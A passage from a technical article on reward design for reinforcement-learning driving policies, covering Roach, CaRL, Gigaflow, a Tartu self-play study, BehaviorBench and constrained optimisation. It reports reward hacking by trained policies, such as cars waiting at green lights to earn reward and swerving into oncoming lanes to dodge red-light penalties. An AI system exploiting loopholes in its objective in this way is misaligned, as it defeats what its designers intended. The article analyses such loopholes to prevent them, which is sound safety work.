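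Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training may still fail to find it. Müller and Kudenko show that the extra reward can have the wrong sign for small improvements. With a discount of 0.99 and a potential equal to the metres covered, a car that is 500 metres along its route must gain more than 5 metres in one step before the extra reward turns positive. At ten steps per second, that is over 180 km/h. If the potential is instead minus the distance remaining, a car with 500 metres to go gets 5 points per step for standing still. These extra rewards cancel out over a whole drive, but they could easily teach a policy the wrong behaviour at the start of training.

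Müller and Kudenko also tested a simple grid world in which the potential was the true value of each state, which is the best possible guidance. Training still failed to converge within 100,000 steps when the initial value estimates were too high or too low.

The guarantee also preserves any flaw in the original reward. If that reward prefers a crash to staying parked, so will the shaped one.

### How a car learned to wait at green lights

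All eight teams mentioned earlier tuned their rewards by trial and error, which probably removes the most obvious loopholes. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in published driving work. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm, simulator and training length the team used. If the team then compares several algorithms on that reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

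In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) first rewarded driving at a desired speed and staying near the lane centre. The trained cars weaved from side to side because weaving received almost as much reward as driving straight, so the team added a third term that rewarded pointing along the lane.

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, built on this design to train Roach, a policy for the CARLA simulator. At each step, Roach receives

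$$r = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{desired}}|}{6} - 0.5\,\Delta_p - \Delta_r$$

where $v$ is its speed in metres per second, $\Delta_p$ is its distance in metres from the centre of the planned lane, and $\Delta_r$ is the angle in radians between the car and the lane. It loses another 0.1 for any noticeable change in steering. A collision, a red-light violation or a stop-sign violation ends the drive with a penalty.

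Hand-written rules set the desired speed at 6 m/s on a clear road and lower it to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. A car standing at a red light is therefore at the desired speed and earns the full point ten times a second, the same reward it would earn for perfect driving on a clear road.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, retrained Roach and found that it sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly. A car that waits through the green phase earns almost no reward for a few seconds, then starts earning it again when the light turns red. Waiting also carries no risk of a collision.

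A rough calculation shows when waiting earns more than driving. If the light is red 80% of the time, waiting earns an average of 0.8 points per step, which is worth about 80 points in total with the discount of 0.99 used in training. A car that drives on might earn 0.9 points per step, but if it crashes every ten seconds on average, driving is worth only about 45 points. Driving earns more once the car averages over about 80 seconds between crashes.

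Consistent with this, Jaeger and colleagues observed the waiting early in training, and in many runs the policy later stopped doing it. But one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it, presumably because this improved its chances of catching the next red.

Roach ends a drive if the car stands still for 90 seconds, but that rule can hardly deter waiting because, at this discount, a point received 90 seconds from now is worth about a ten-thousandth of a point received now.

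The policy also learns the mistakes in the reward's hand-written rules, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On motorways, Roach slows down for cars in neighbouring lanes because the rules count them as obstacles. It also tends to collide after right turns because the rules cover only a narrow sector ahead and miss vehicles and pedestrians to the right.

### Paying only for the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this sum with a reward that has a single source of points:

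$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route the car completes during the step, so a whole drive can earn at most 100 points. Each $p_{i,t}$ is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points for progress while the car is doing something undesirable. $T$ is the penalty for ending the drive with a major infraction.

The soft penalties work as follows in CARLA:

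| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre (outside junctions) | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h above the limit |
| Predicted collision within one second | 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Harsh braking, acceleration or turning | between 0.5 and 1 for the next 500 steps |

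A drive ends if the car hits something, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays more than 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

This closes the green-light loophole, because a car that isn't moving along its route gets no reward. It also removes the incentive to crash when stuck behind an obstacle, since zero progress multiplied by a penalty is still zero.

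The reward still includes some shaping. Jaeger and colleagues kept the lane-centre factor because without it the policy used the whole width of the road and ignored the lanes. Changing lanes over 40 metres of a 1 km route loses about 2 points, twice the value of $T$. The comfort factor has little effect in CARLA. Its braking limit is 20 m/s², more than twice as hard as an ordinary car can brake, and Jaeger and colleagues admit that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

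The experiments compared the two rewards using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and tested the policies on 36 routes with staged hazards in the CARLA driving simulator. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of simulated time steps that PPO averages over for each update to the policy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

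| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

Roach's step-by-step reward terms helped with small mini-batches, but with large ones its policy got stuck not driving at all on many routes. A stationary car that is centred and pointing the right way loses nothing on the position and heading terms, while an inexperienced policy that moves soon loses points on both. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data reduces the random variation that would otherwise help a policy escape this behaviour.

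That explanation is only a hypothesis. To get the larger mini-batch, they collected four times as much driving before each round of updates. If total driving stayed the same, the policy received a quarter as many updates, so Roach's low score could partly reflect slow learning. By the end of training, its policy had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. But the CaRL reward did better under the same conditions, so the choice of reward did matter.

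Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million time steps, with a mini-batch of 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. Roach, trained with its original settings on 10 million steps, scored 22. The 42-point gap between Roach and the final policy therefore combines the effects of the new reward, 30 times as much data and several changes to the network and its inputs. A rule-based planner given advance information about the hazards scored higher than both, at 73.

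### What a crash costs under this formula

The CaRL reward fails the crash-versus-parked comparison from the previous section. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the crash, so it scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. The training routes are about 1 km long, so driving earns 100 points per kilometre, and a car that crashed every 10 metres would score the same as a parked one. For a car with the crash rate of a sober 16-year-old to score the same as a parked one, the crash penalty $T$ would have to be about 11 million.

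Jaeger and colleagues kept $T$ small so that the policy would not lose points for starting to drive early in training. This reasoning is sound for that stage. With $T$ at 1, a car that drives more than 10 metres before crashing scores higher than one that stays parked. With $T$ above 50, which the halfway comparison requires, any policy that usually crashes before the halfway point would score higher by staying parked. But this justifies a small penalty only early in training. A designer could raise the penalty as the policy improves, as Knox and colleagues propose, but the CaRL paper describes no such increase.

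They also argue that a crash ends the drive, which can itself be a large penalty, as the previous section showed. But that penalty shrinks as the car nears its destination. With 2% of the route left, the car loses at most 3 points by crashing.

Discounting weakens the argument much further. CaRL averages 16.4 km/h on the benchmark, which on a 1 km route earns about 0.046 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the car's remaining progress is worth only about 4.6 points now, however far it has to go. A car that crashes immediately therefore loses about 5.6 points, including $T$.

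Suppose the car can pull out into traffic now or wait ten seconds for a clear gap. Waiting lowers the discounted return by about 2.9 points because it delays all later rewards. A policy that maximised this return would pull out even if the risk of a crash were about 50%. If pulling out also triggered the time-to-collision penalty, the highest risk the policy would accept would fall to about 20%, which is still far too high. With $T$ at 1,000 and no time-to-collision penalty, that limit would be about 0.3%.

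The trained policy was far less reckless than that. On the benchmark it had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach and 98% fewer with pedestrians. As with the self-play policies in the previous section, what the formula would tolerate is a poor guide to how often the car actually crashes. But the formula can't be relied on to rule out a bad gamble if the policy finds one during training.

The same reward had a loophole when Jaeger and colleagues used it in nuPlan, a simulator that replays 15-second clips of real traffic. A car that finished its route early could earn no more points, so it lost nothing by crashing. The policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and did less to avoid collisions. The team fixed this by adding a survival bonus of up to 60 points for lasting the whole clip and scaling the original reward to 40% of its value.

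The bonus also changes how crashing compares with staying parked. A car that crashes halfway along its route and halfway through the clip now gets 49.6 points, while one that stays still gets 60. Driving now scores higher on average than staying still if the car succeeds in more than about one clip in five. That threshold is very lenient, but better than before.

Like Roach's speed term, the survival bonus rewards a car for letting time pass. A policy can't exploit this in nuPlan because every clip lasts 15 seconds, so waiting can't increase the total. In a simulator where the drive continues until the car arrives, the same bonus would reward the car for delaying its arrival.

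Additive rewards can also be useful. When Jaeger and colleagues summed separate terms for speed, comfort and time to collision, weighted as in nuPlan's scoring, the score in reactive traffic rose from 90.6 to 93.1, although they also doubled the training data. They don't recommend this reward in general, because in CARLA it led policies back towards not driving. In nuPlan, each clip starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed, so the policy can't avoid driving altogether.

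### Red lights and stop signs in Tartu

Sisask trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to use them in a real car. The reward has terms for both results and habits:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint (about 5 seconds apart) | +0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | up to −1, and more at speed |
| Crossing a stop line while its light is red | up to −1 |
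| Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 |
| Each step away from the preferred lane position | up to about −0.0025 per metre |
| Each step facing against the lane | up to about −0.025 |
| Each step moving along the road at 2.5 m/s or more | up to +0.00025 |

The penalties vary between the simulated cars during training, to produce a mix of driving styles. In the tests they were at their maximum.

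Of the two policies, the one better at completing routes had a driving score of 29 on CARLA's test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's policy. Red-light and stop-sign violations were common. To find out why, the team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and 117 stop-sign violations.

In about 16% of the red-light cases (roughly 18), the policy exploited how the simulator represents traffic lights. Each light is a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, so the policy swerved into the oncoming lane, drove round the line and avoided the penalty.

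The formula may explain why this was worthwhile. If the simulator treats a car in the oncoming lane as facing the wrong way, the car loses about 0.25 points per second there. The penalty for a detour of a second or two is therefore smaller than the 1 point for crossing the red line, and the car reaches its next waypoint sooner than if it had waited.

In the other 84% of cases, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. Training doesn't penalize this, because the car isn't touching the line while the light is red. But in testing, CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

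Most of the stop-sign violations also came from a difference in rules. The map of Tartu doesn't distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, and give-way signs are much more common there, so the team treated every line as a give-way line and set no penalty for driving across. In 62% of the violations, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

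Those 16 cases are a safety problem, but they aren't clearly reward hacking. The reward has no penalty for failing to give way, so the policy wasn't evading one. The reward also doesn't penalise dangerous moments that end without a collision.

In a separate test, Sisask set up 63 encounters in which two cars, both driven by the policy, met at a junction or roundabout, with a stop line in front of one of them. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one encounter. The policy had learned to coordinate with copies of itself, apparently without using the stop lines.

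A method from Knox and colleagues helps distinguish these failures. The designer takes a recording of the bad behaviour, makes the smallest change that removes the fault, and calculates the return of both versions under the training reward. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Swerving round the red line would probably score higher than waiting. For a car already past the line when the light changes, the traffic-light term is zero whether or not CARLA would count a violation, so the mismatch is between the reward's rule and CARLA's.

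Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Sisask proposes an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light. Fixing the mismatch requires making the training rule and the test rule agree. The missing reward for giving way is hard to write because the team has not found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a line. Data from human drivers may be more practical for this failure.

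Training also won't necessarily find a loophole. As far as Sisask can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights in much the same way, yet it rarely ran a red light. The study doesn't explain the difference.

### What to check before and after training

A designer can find many of these problems by imagining drives, such as parking, circling, waiting at a light or crashing halfway, and using the formula to work out the return of each by hand. For Roach, a minute at a red light earns up to 600 points and a kilometre of perfect driving at top speed earns about 1,670, so the formula rewards time as well as progress.

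It also helps to ask whether the policy can increase its total reward by making the drive longer, and what reward it can still lose after reaching its goal. Asking the second question would have exposed the nuPlan problem. Knox and colleagues recommend looking for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice. For example, separate penalties for collisions and repair costs count the same damage twice. Comparing the training rules with the test rules line by line would have predicted most of the Tartu violations.

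Other problems appear only after a policy has trained on the reward. Someone could have calculated the return from swerving round a red line, but only if they had thought of that behaviour first. The effect of mini-batch size on Roach depended on the learning algorithm as well as the formula, so calculating returns would not have revealed it.

A policy can also learn unsafe behavior that doesn't come from the reward. Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy an image of the road with the planned route drawn on it. Even when the reward allowed the car to choose its own lane, it kept following the drawn route and changed lanes at fixed points, sometimes into other cars. The team then drew the route only inside junctions and gave the policy a wider view. Vehicle collisions fell by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns. The driving score dropped from 41 to 31 and stayed low until they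 trained the policy on more data.

Once a designer has seen a fault, changing the reward is hard to avoid. Knox and colleagues accept such changes when the behaviour shows that the reward measures the wrong thing, or when the change affects only a separate shaping term. The new formula needs the same checks as the old one. For example, the penalty that Sisask proposes for driving through a junction on red could also penalise a car that entered on green and is still clearing the junction when the light turns red. If the penalty applied at every step, that car could reduce its total penalty by speeding up.

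## How is progress balanced against caution?

Even a reward without loopholes can make a car drive too aggressively or too cautiously. Much depends on how much return the car loses by waiting, a number that designers rarely write down.

### The price of waiting

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. The car can pull out into the oncoming lane now, with a probability $p$ of crashing, or wait until the road is clear and then pass safely. Let $V$ be the return the car still expects if it passes now without a crash, $C$ the crash penalty and $W$ the return it loses by waiting. If a crash ends the drive, passing now is worth $(1-p)V - pC$ on average, and waiting is worth $V - W$. The two are equal when

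$$p^* = \frac{W}{V + C}$$

A policy that maximises return pulls out whenever the risk is below $p^*$.

The value of $W$ depends on how the objective rewards progress. In the table, the car has 1 km left to drive at 10 m/s and would have to wait 30 seconds.

| Reward for progress | $V$ | $W$ | $p^*$ if $C$ = 100 | $p^*$ if $C$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per second at full speed, for the next 100 seconds only | 100 | 30 | 15% | 0.3% |
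| 100 points on arrival, minus 0.1 per second | 90 | 3 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| 100 points spread along the route | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, discounted by 0.999 every tenth of a second | 63 | 16 | 10% | 0.16% |

Under the speed reward, waiting loses the car points because the drive lasts a fixed time and the car can't make up the lost seconds. If the drive ended only on arrival, the car would collect those points later and $W$ would be zero. A time penalty sets the loss from waiting explicitly, here at 0.1 points per second.

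A finite route reward is the same whenever the car arrives. Without a discount, waiting loses nothing, and the best policy would wait behind an abandoned van forever. A discount reduces the value of arriving late, but few designers choose it with that effect in mind. Many also end the drive after a long standstill. If the van is still there at that limit, the car loses all of $V$ by waiting, and in the undiscounted example with $C$ = 100 the acceptable risk rises from zero to 50%.

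For comparison, suppose the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour and a crash costs the $56,000 calculated earlier for deaths alone. A 30-second wait then costs 17 cents, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a crash risk above about 1 in 340,000. If five other cars with one occupant each are stuck behind, the wait costs six times as much and the threshold rises to about 1 in 56,000. Published rewards seldom include delay to other people, so they can set the penalty for waiting too low, as well as the penalty for crashing.

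### Why one weighting gives one compromise

Driving policies can be compared by their average speed and crash rate. Some are bad choices because another policy is both faster and safer. The rest form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

In an invented example, a cautious policy averages 20 km/h with 1 crash per million kilometres, a moderate one 28 km/h with 4 crashes, and a brisk one 32 km/h with 10. All three are on the Pareto front. If the objective is speed minus $w$ times the number of crashes per million kilometres, the moderate policy scores highest when $w$ is between about 0.67 and 2.67. The brisk policy scores highest below that range, and the cautious one above it. A fixed weight therefore picks one point on the front, and the designer usually finds out which one only after training.

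Some policies on the front can't be reached with any weighting. If the moderate policy averaged 23 km/h, it would still be on the front, since neither of the other two policies beats it on both measures. But at every value of $w$, at least one of them would score higher. To get the moderate policy, a designer would need a different kind of objective, such as a cap on crashes.

### Training one policy under many weightings

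With a fixed reward, moving to another point on the front means training again. Reward conditioning avoids this by varying the weights during training and giving them to the policy as an input. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used it in Gigaflow, where every simulated road user draws its own weights $c$ at random. Training maximises the average return over all the draws:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta(a \mid o,\,c)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_j c_j\, r_{j,t}\Big]$$

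Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $r_{j,t}$ for the $j$-th reward term at step $t$. The terms cover reaching goals, avoiding collisions, lane position, red lights and stop signs, and limits on acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).

One network controls up to 150 road users in each simulated world. Because their reward weights differ, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. For each road user, the policy observes that user's own weights but not those of the vehicles nearby, so it has to cope with drivers with unknown priorities.

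An operator can choose the trained policy's driving style by setting the weights, without retraining it. For example, lowering the red-light weight made the policy more likely to run red lights to reach its goal.

Gigaflow drove over 3 million km between incidents in a test with weights that prioritized safety. That is 17.5 years of continuous driving at an average of about 20 km/h. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this distance with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco.

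The comparison favors the policy because every vehicle in the test used the same network with safety-first weights, unlike in real traffic. The test also reduced the random noise in the vehicles' movements and let the policy act more often than in training, so the result doesn't show how much of the safety came from the weights.

### How much control the weights give

Randomising the weights doesn't guarantee that a policy responds to them, so Sisask checked this in the Tartu study by recording collisions late in training. Vehicles with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, though only about 19% of random pairs of vehicles would include one. Vehicles with a very low weight on leaving the road also did so more often, but raising that weight above 0.25 made no further difference.

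*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a more detailed check, using a conditioned policy with three preset styles:

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which it loses points | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Base collision penalty | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time to collision below which it loses points | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

Going too fast or closing in too quickly on the car ahead carries a penalty of 0.1 points per step, or one point per second. For the cautious style, about three seconds of closing in too quickly therefore carries the same penalty as a low-speed crash.

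In rule-based traffic, the aggressive style had the most collisions, while the normal and cautious styles had similarly few. The cautious style was slower than the normal one, and it was also less comfortable because it kept adjusting its speed to hold a large gap. With no visible reduction in its own collisions to offset this, it was probably not on the Pareto front for these three measures.

The researchers also changed one setting of the normal style at a time. Unchanged, it averaged 8.95 m/s and caused a collision in 3.7% of 1,000 difficult scenarios. Halving its speed limit cut the average speed by 2.23 m/s but the collision rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing the time-to-collision penalty raised speed by 0.74 m/s and collisions by 1.1 points. Keeping a safe gap apparently prevented more collisions than driving slowly everywhere, with less loss of speed. That 1.1-point difference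 is only 11 collisions, though, so the speed lost per collision avoided is uncertain.

Caution can also vary with the situation while the weights stay the same. *Pictura* trains a conditioned policy on rendered camera views in which walls and vehicles hide part of the road. *Pictura* reports that the policy learned to slow down where its view ended and speed up again once the road was clear.

With reward conditioning, the designer must still choose a range for each weight before training. Settings near the edge of several ranges at once will be rare in the training data.

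### A "careful driver" that gets stuck

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a policy that drives from camera images. They first trained a small teacher policy by self-play, giving it exact positions and random reward weights. They then trained a larger, camera-based student to copy the teacher, giving it the same weights as an input. For testing, they fixed the weights at a "careful-driver" setting.

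This setting uses the highest training values for the collision, off-road, comfort, lane-alignment and red-light weights. If the weights were drawn independently at random, all five would fall in the top tenth of their ranges in only 1 of 100,000 simulated drives. The policy therefore has to generalise from drives with somewhat different weights.

The careful driver also accepts some crash risk to avoid waiting. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a crash at 5 m/s loses 3.5. The teacher's discount is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so a car ten seconds from its goal loses about 0.03 points by waiting ten seconds before it goes. Counting only these terms, waiting to avoid a crash is the better choice once the crash risk exceeds about 0.7%. Training drives last at most 20 seconds, and if waiting would use up the time and forfeit the goal reward, the threshold rises to about 22%.

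Rowe and colleagues describe a small time penalty as a way to discourage stalling, but their formula applies it only when the car is moving or accelerating, so a stationary car does not incur it. The pressure to move comes instead from the goal, the discount, the time limit and a small reward for driving above 2.5 m/s.

HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, scores driving by multiplying the share of the route completed by a measure of safety and comfort. The student averaged 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. In the hardest scenarios, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the student scored 21.6 and the imitation-trained network scored 32.5. The student often yielded to those vehicles and got stuck, while the imitation-trained network tended to drive fast enough to escape them.

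When the self-play policy collided, its average speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitating policy. A crash at the higher speed carries about seven times as much energy. The self-play policy's failures may therefore be safer despite its lower benchmark score in these scenarios, although average impact speed doesn't show how often each policy crashed. The team tested only one setting, so the results don't show whether the careful weights or the self-play training caused the yielding.

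### When waiting scores the same as crashing

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* also introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that varies the traffic around the car. It scores each scenario as

$$S = (1 - I_{\text{crash}})(1 - I_{\text{off}})\,I_{\text{goal}}\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comf}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

The three $I$ terms are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the car causes a collision, leaves the road or reaches its goal, respectively. The terms in the last bracket measure comfort, alignment with the lane and distance from its centre.

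A planner that never takes a gap doesn't reach its goal, so $I_{\text{goal}}$ and its score are both zero, however safely it waited. A planner that causes a crash also scores zero. If waiting would use up the time, then in the notation of the van example $W$ equals $V$ and $C$ is zero, so $p^*$ is 100% and the planner should try any gap that offers some chance of success.

Three of the five planners in the benchmark's main results show the trade-off most clearly. PDM is a conservative rule-based planner that considers 15 speed profiles along its lane and can't change lanes. The RL policy learned by self-play with the PPO algorithm and a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The hybrid uses PDM whenever at least one of the 15 speed profiles scores above zero. Otherwise, it simulates the RL policy's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks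 the one with the best score. The table gives mean scores out of 100 on 1,000 scenarios chosen for their difficult interactions.

| Surrounding traffic | PDM | RL policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Copies of the RL policy | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| Replayed human driving | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Aggressive | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Normal | 14 | 43 | 47 |
| Cautious | 8 | 40 | 39 |

In rule-based traffic, PDM caused a collision in 1.7% of these scenarios but reached its goal in 25%. The RL policy reached its goal in 80% and caused a collision in 4.0%. The hybrid reached its goal in 77% and caused a collision in 0.8%, the lowest rate of the three. Caution alone doesn't explain PDM's low completion rate, because some of the scenarios require a lane change. The hybrid has an advantage because it chooses its fallback actions with the benchmark's own formula.

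PDM did much better on 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, scoring 64 in rule-based traffic, compared with 58 for the RL policy and 69 for the hybrid. On an established nuPlan test made up mostly of routine driving, PDM scored 92.1, the hybrid 92.5 and the RL policy 67.2. A test with few difficult gaps is therefore a poor measure of whether a planner can take one.

### Learning to rely on other drivers' caution

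The RL policy's safety depended heavily on how the other vehicles were controlled. In the difficult scenarios, it caused collisions in 0.5% of cases when driving among copies of itself, 4.0% in rule-based traffic and 21.2% among replayed human drivers. The last figure overstates the danger, because replayed vehicles never brake for the car.

The van example suggests why this happens. In self-play, the policy learns how risky it is to pull out by seeing how its copies respond. If they always make room, $p$ is close to zero, and even a small penalty for waiting makes pulling out worthwhile. A rule-based car that doesn't make room raises the risk, but the policy still acts on what it learned from its copies. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this kind of divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

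More training with the same opponents didn't fix the problem. Over 100 billion training steps, the RL policy's collision rate remained about ten times as high in rule-based traffic as among copies of itself, with no steady improvement. The gap was larger with the more detailed reward described earlier.

Training on a greater variety of roads reduced collisions in tests by Cornelisse and colleagues. Policies trained by self-play on ten maps caused collisions in 42.8% of scenarios with rule-based traffic, compared with 3.2% for those trained on 10,000 maps. Training on 50,000 maps brought no further improvement, with a collision rate of 3.8%.

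Another remedy is to vary the drivers through reward conditioning, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits for Gigaflow's robustness. In the paper's own results, however, the conditioned policy, set to the normal style, caused collisions in 3.7% of the difficult scenarios with rule-based traffic, only slightly less than the unconditioned policy's 4.0%. The two policies also differed in their rewards and controls, and Gigaflow trained on about ten times as many steps, so these results don't isolate the effect of conditioning.

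### Can too much caution cause crashes?

A car that brakes or stops when others expect it to keep going can be hit from behind or block the road. The BehaviorBench results contain some evidence of the first problem. The table shows how often each planner caused a collision in the difficult scenarios, for each style of surrounding traffic. It includes the other two planners, a simple rule-based lane follower and a network called SMART that imitates human drivers.

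| Planner | Aggressive traffic | Normal traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane follower | 6.9% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| PDM | 3.4% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| RL policy | 3.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| SMART | 17.9% | 22.9% | 35.7% |
| Hybrid | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

All five planners caused the most collisions in cautious traffic and the fewest in aggressive traffic. The same was true in the randomly chosen scenarios. The benchmark counts driving into a stopped or slower vehicle ahead as the planner's fault, so the pattern could be explained by planners hitting cautious cars from behind.

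This pattern has other explanations. The simulator removes vehicles that reach their goals, so aggressive traffic may clear the road sooner. The scenarios also start from recorded human driving, and a cautious car that begins above 10 m/s has a reason to slow down from the start. The published figures don't separate rear-end crashes from other types. The pattern is consistent, but it is only weak evidence about how often human drivers would hit an over-cautious car on a real road.

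The evidence for blocked roads is more direct, though it also comes from simulation. PDM's score fell from 21 in aggressive traffic to 8 in cautious traffic, largely because yielding vehicles blocked it. In one scenario, a cautious car waited at a junction throughout, while the human driver in the original recording had entered at once. Sisask's policy got stuck in 17% of its CARLA scenarios. In some of these, its car tried to pass a vehicle while another was approaching, and it and the approaching car both braked and didn't move again.

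In BehaviorBench, a planner that brakes for no reason can cause a crash without raising its at-fault collision rate. The benchmark doesn't count a stationary car as at fault when another vehicle hits it, and it counts a moving car hit from behind as at fault only if that car was changing lanes. In the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the policy trained on 50,000 maps was involved in collisions in 7.6% of scenarios with rule-based traffic and was at fault in 3.8%. The figures don't show how many of the other collisions followed unnecessary braking.

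## Should safety be a penalty, a limit or a higher-ranked rule?

Most of the objectives so far treat a crash as a penalty that enough progress can offset. A designer can instead set a limit on risk or rank safety above every other goal, which may change how the car behaves in the same situation.

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid line. The car can wait for the van to leave, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the line, which leaves more room if a door opens. The figures are illustrative.

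| Option | Time lost | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 60 seconds | 1 in 10 million |
| Squeeze past | 2 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |
| Swing out | 5 seconds | 1 in 1 million |

If the objective deducts 1 point per second and a penalty for a crash, the best choice depends on the size of the penalty. Squeezing past scores highest when the penalty is below about 30,000 points, swinging out when it is between about 30,000 and 61 million, and waiting when it is above about 61 million.

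Now suppose the designer sets a limit of 1 crash per 100,000 vans. Squeezing past every van would break that limit, but swinging out would stay within it and is faster than waiting. If the designer instead ranks crash risk above delay, the car waits, even if the van will be there all day, because waiting carries the lowest risk.

### How training turns a limit into a price

The standard model for a limit is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step the policy receives a reward $r_t$ and, separately, a safety cost $c_t$ that is never negative. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

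$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Nobody knows in advance which policies satisfy the limit, so training can't simply search among them. The usual method, which Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also build on, is to combine both quantities in a Lagrangian:

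$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of safety cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

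In the van scene, the limit is 10 crashes per million vans. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and rises by 100 points for every crash per million above the limit. If the policy always takes the option that scores best at the current price, training goes as follows:

| Update | Multiplier (points per crash) | Best option | Crashes per million | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Squeeze past | 100 | +9,000 |
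| 2 | 9,000 | Squeeze past | 100 | +9,000 |
| 3 | 18,000 | Squeeze past | 100 | +9,000 |
| 4 | 27,000 | Squeeze past | 100 | +9,000 |
| 5 | 36,000 | Swing out | 1 | −900 |
| 6 to 11 | 35,100 down to 30,600 | Swing out | 1 | −900 each time |
| 12 | 29,700 | Squeeze past | 100 | +9,000 |

From then on, the multiplier moves up and down around 30,300, the crash penalty at which squeezing past and swinging out score the same. The objective therefore still contains a crash penalty, but training sets its size. The designer only has to choose a crash rate, which is easy to compare with that of human drivers. With a hand-picked penalty, the designer would have to work out the indifference point to make that comparison.

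A neural network changes more gradually than this, but the multiplier can still overshoot. Li, Kooij and Spaan add a term that grows with the square of the excess cost, which helps pull the policy towards the limit. Like fixed weights, the multiplier method maximises a weighted sum at any moment, so it may alternate between a cautious and a brisk policy and miss a moderate one that no weight would select.

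### What an average allows

In the repeating part of this example, the car squeezes past one van in eleven. This is also what the objective asks for. Always swinging out would cause only 1 crash per million vans, well within the limit, so the policy with the highest return uses the rest of the allowance to save time:

$$\tfrac{1}{11} \times 100 + \tfrac{10}{11} \times 1 = 10 \text{ crashes per million vans}$$

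Each time the car squeezes past, its risk is ten times the limit, yet the policy satisfies the constraint. In the same way, careful driving on quiet roads could offset reckless driving at one junction or near cyclists. Protecting each group or place requires a separate cost and limit for each.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. Li, Kooij and Spaan multiply costs by 0.975 for every quarter of a second into the future in their driving experiments, so a crash 30 seconds away counts for about 5% of one now. They lower the limit to compensate, using a formula that is exact if costs are spread evenly over the drive.

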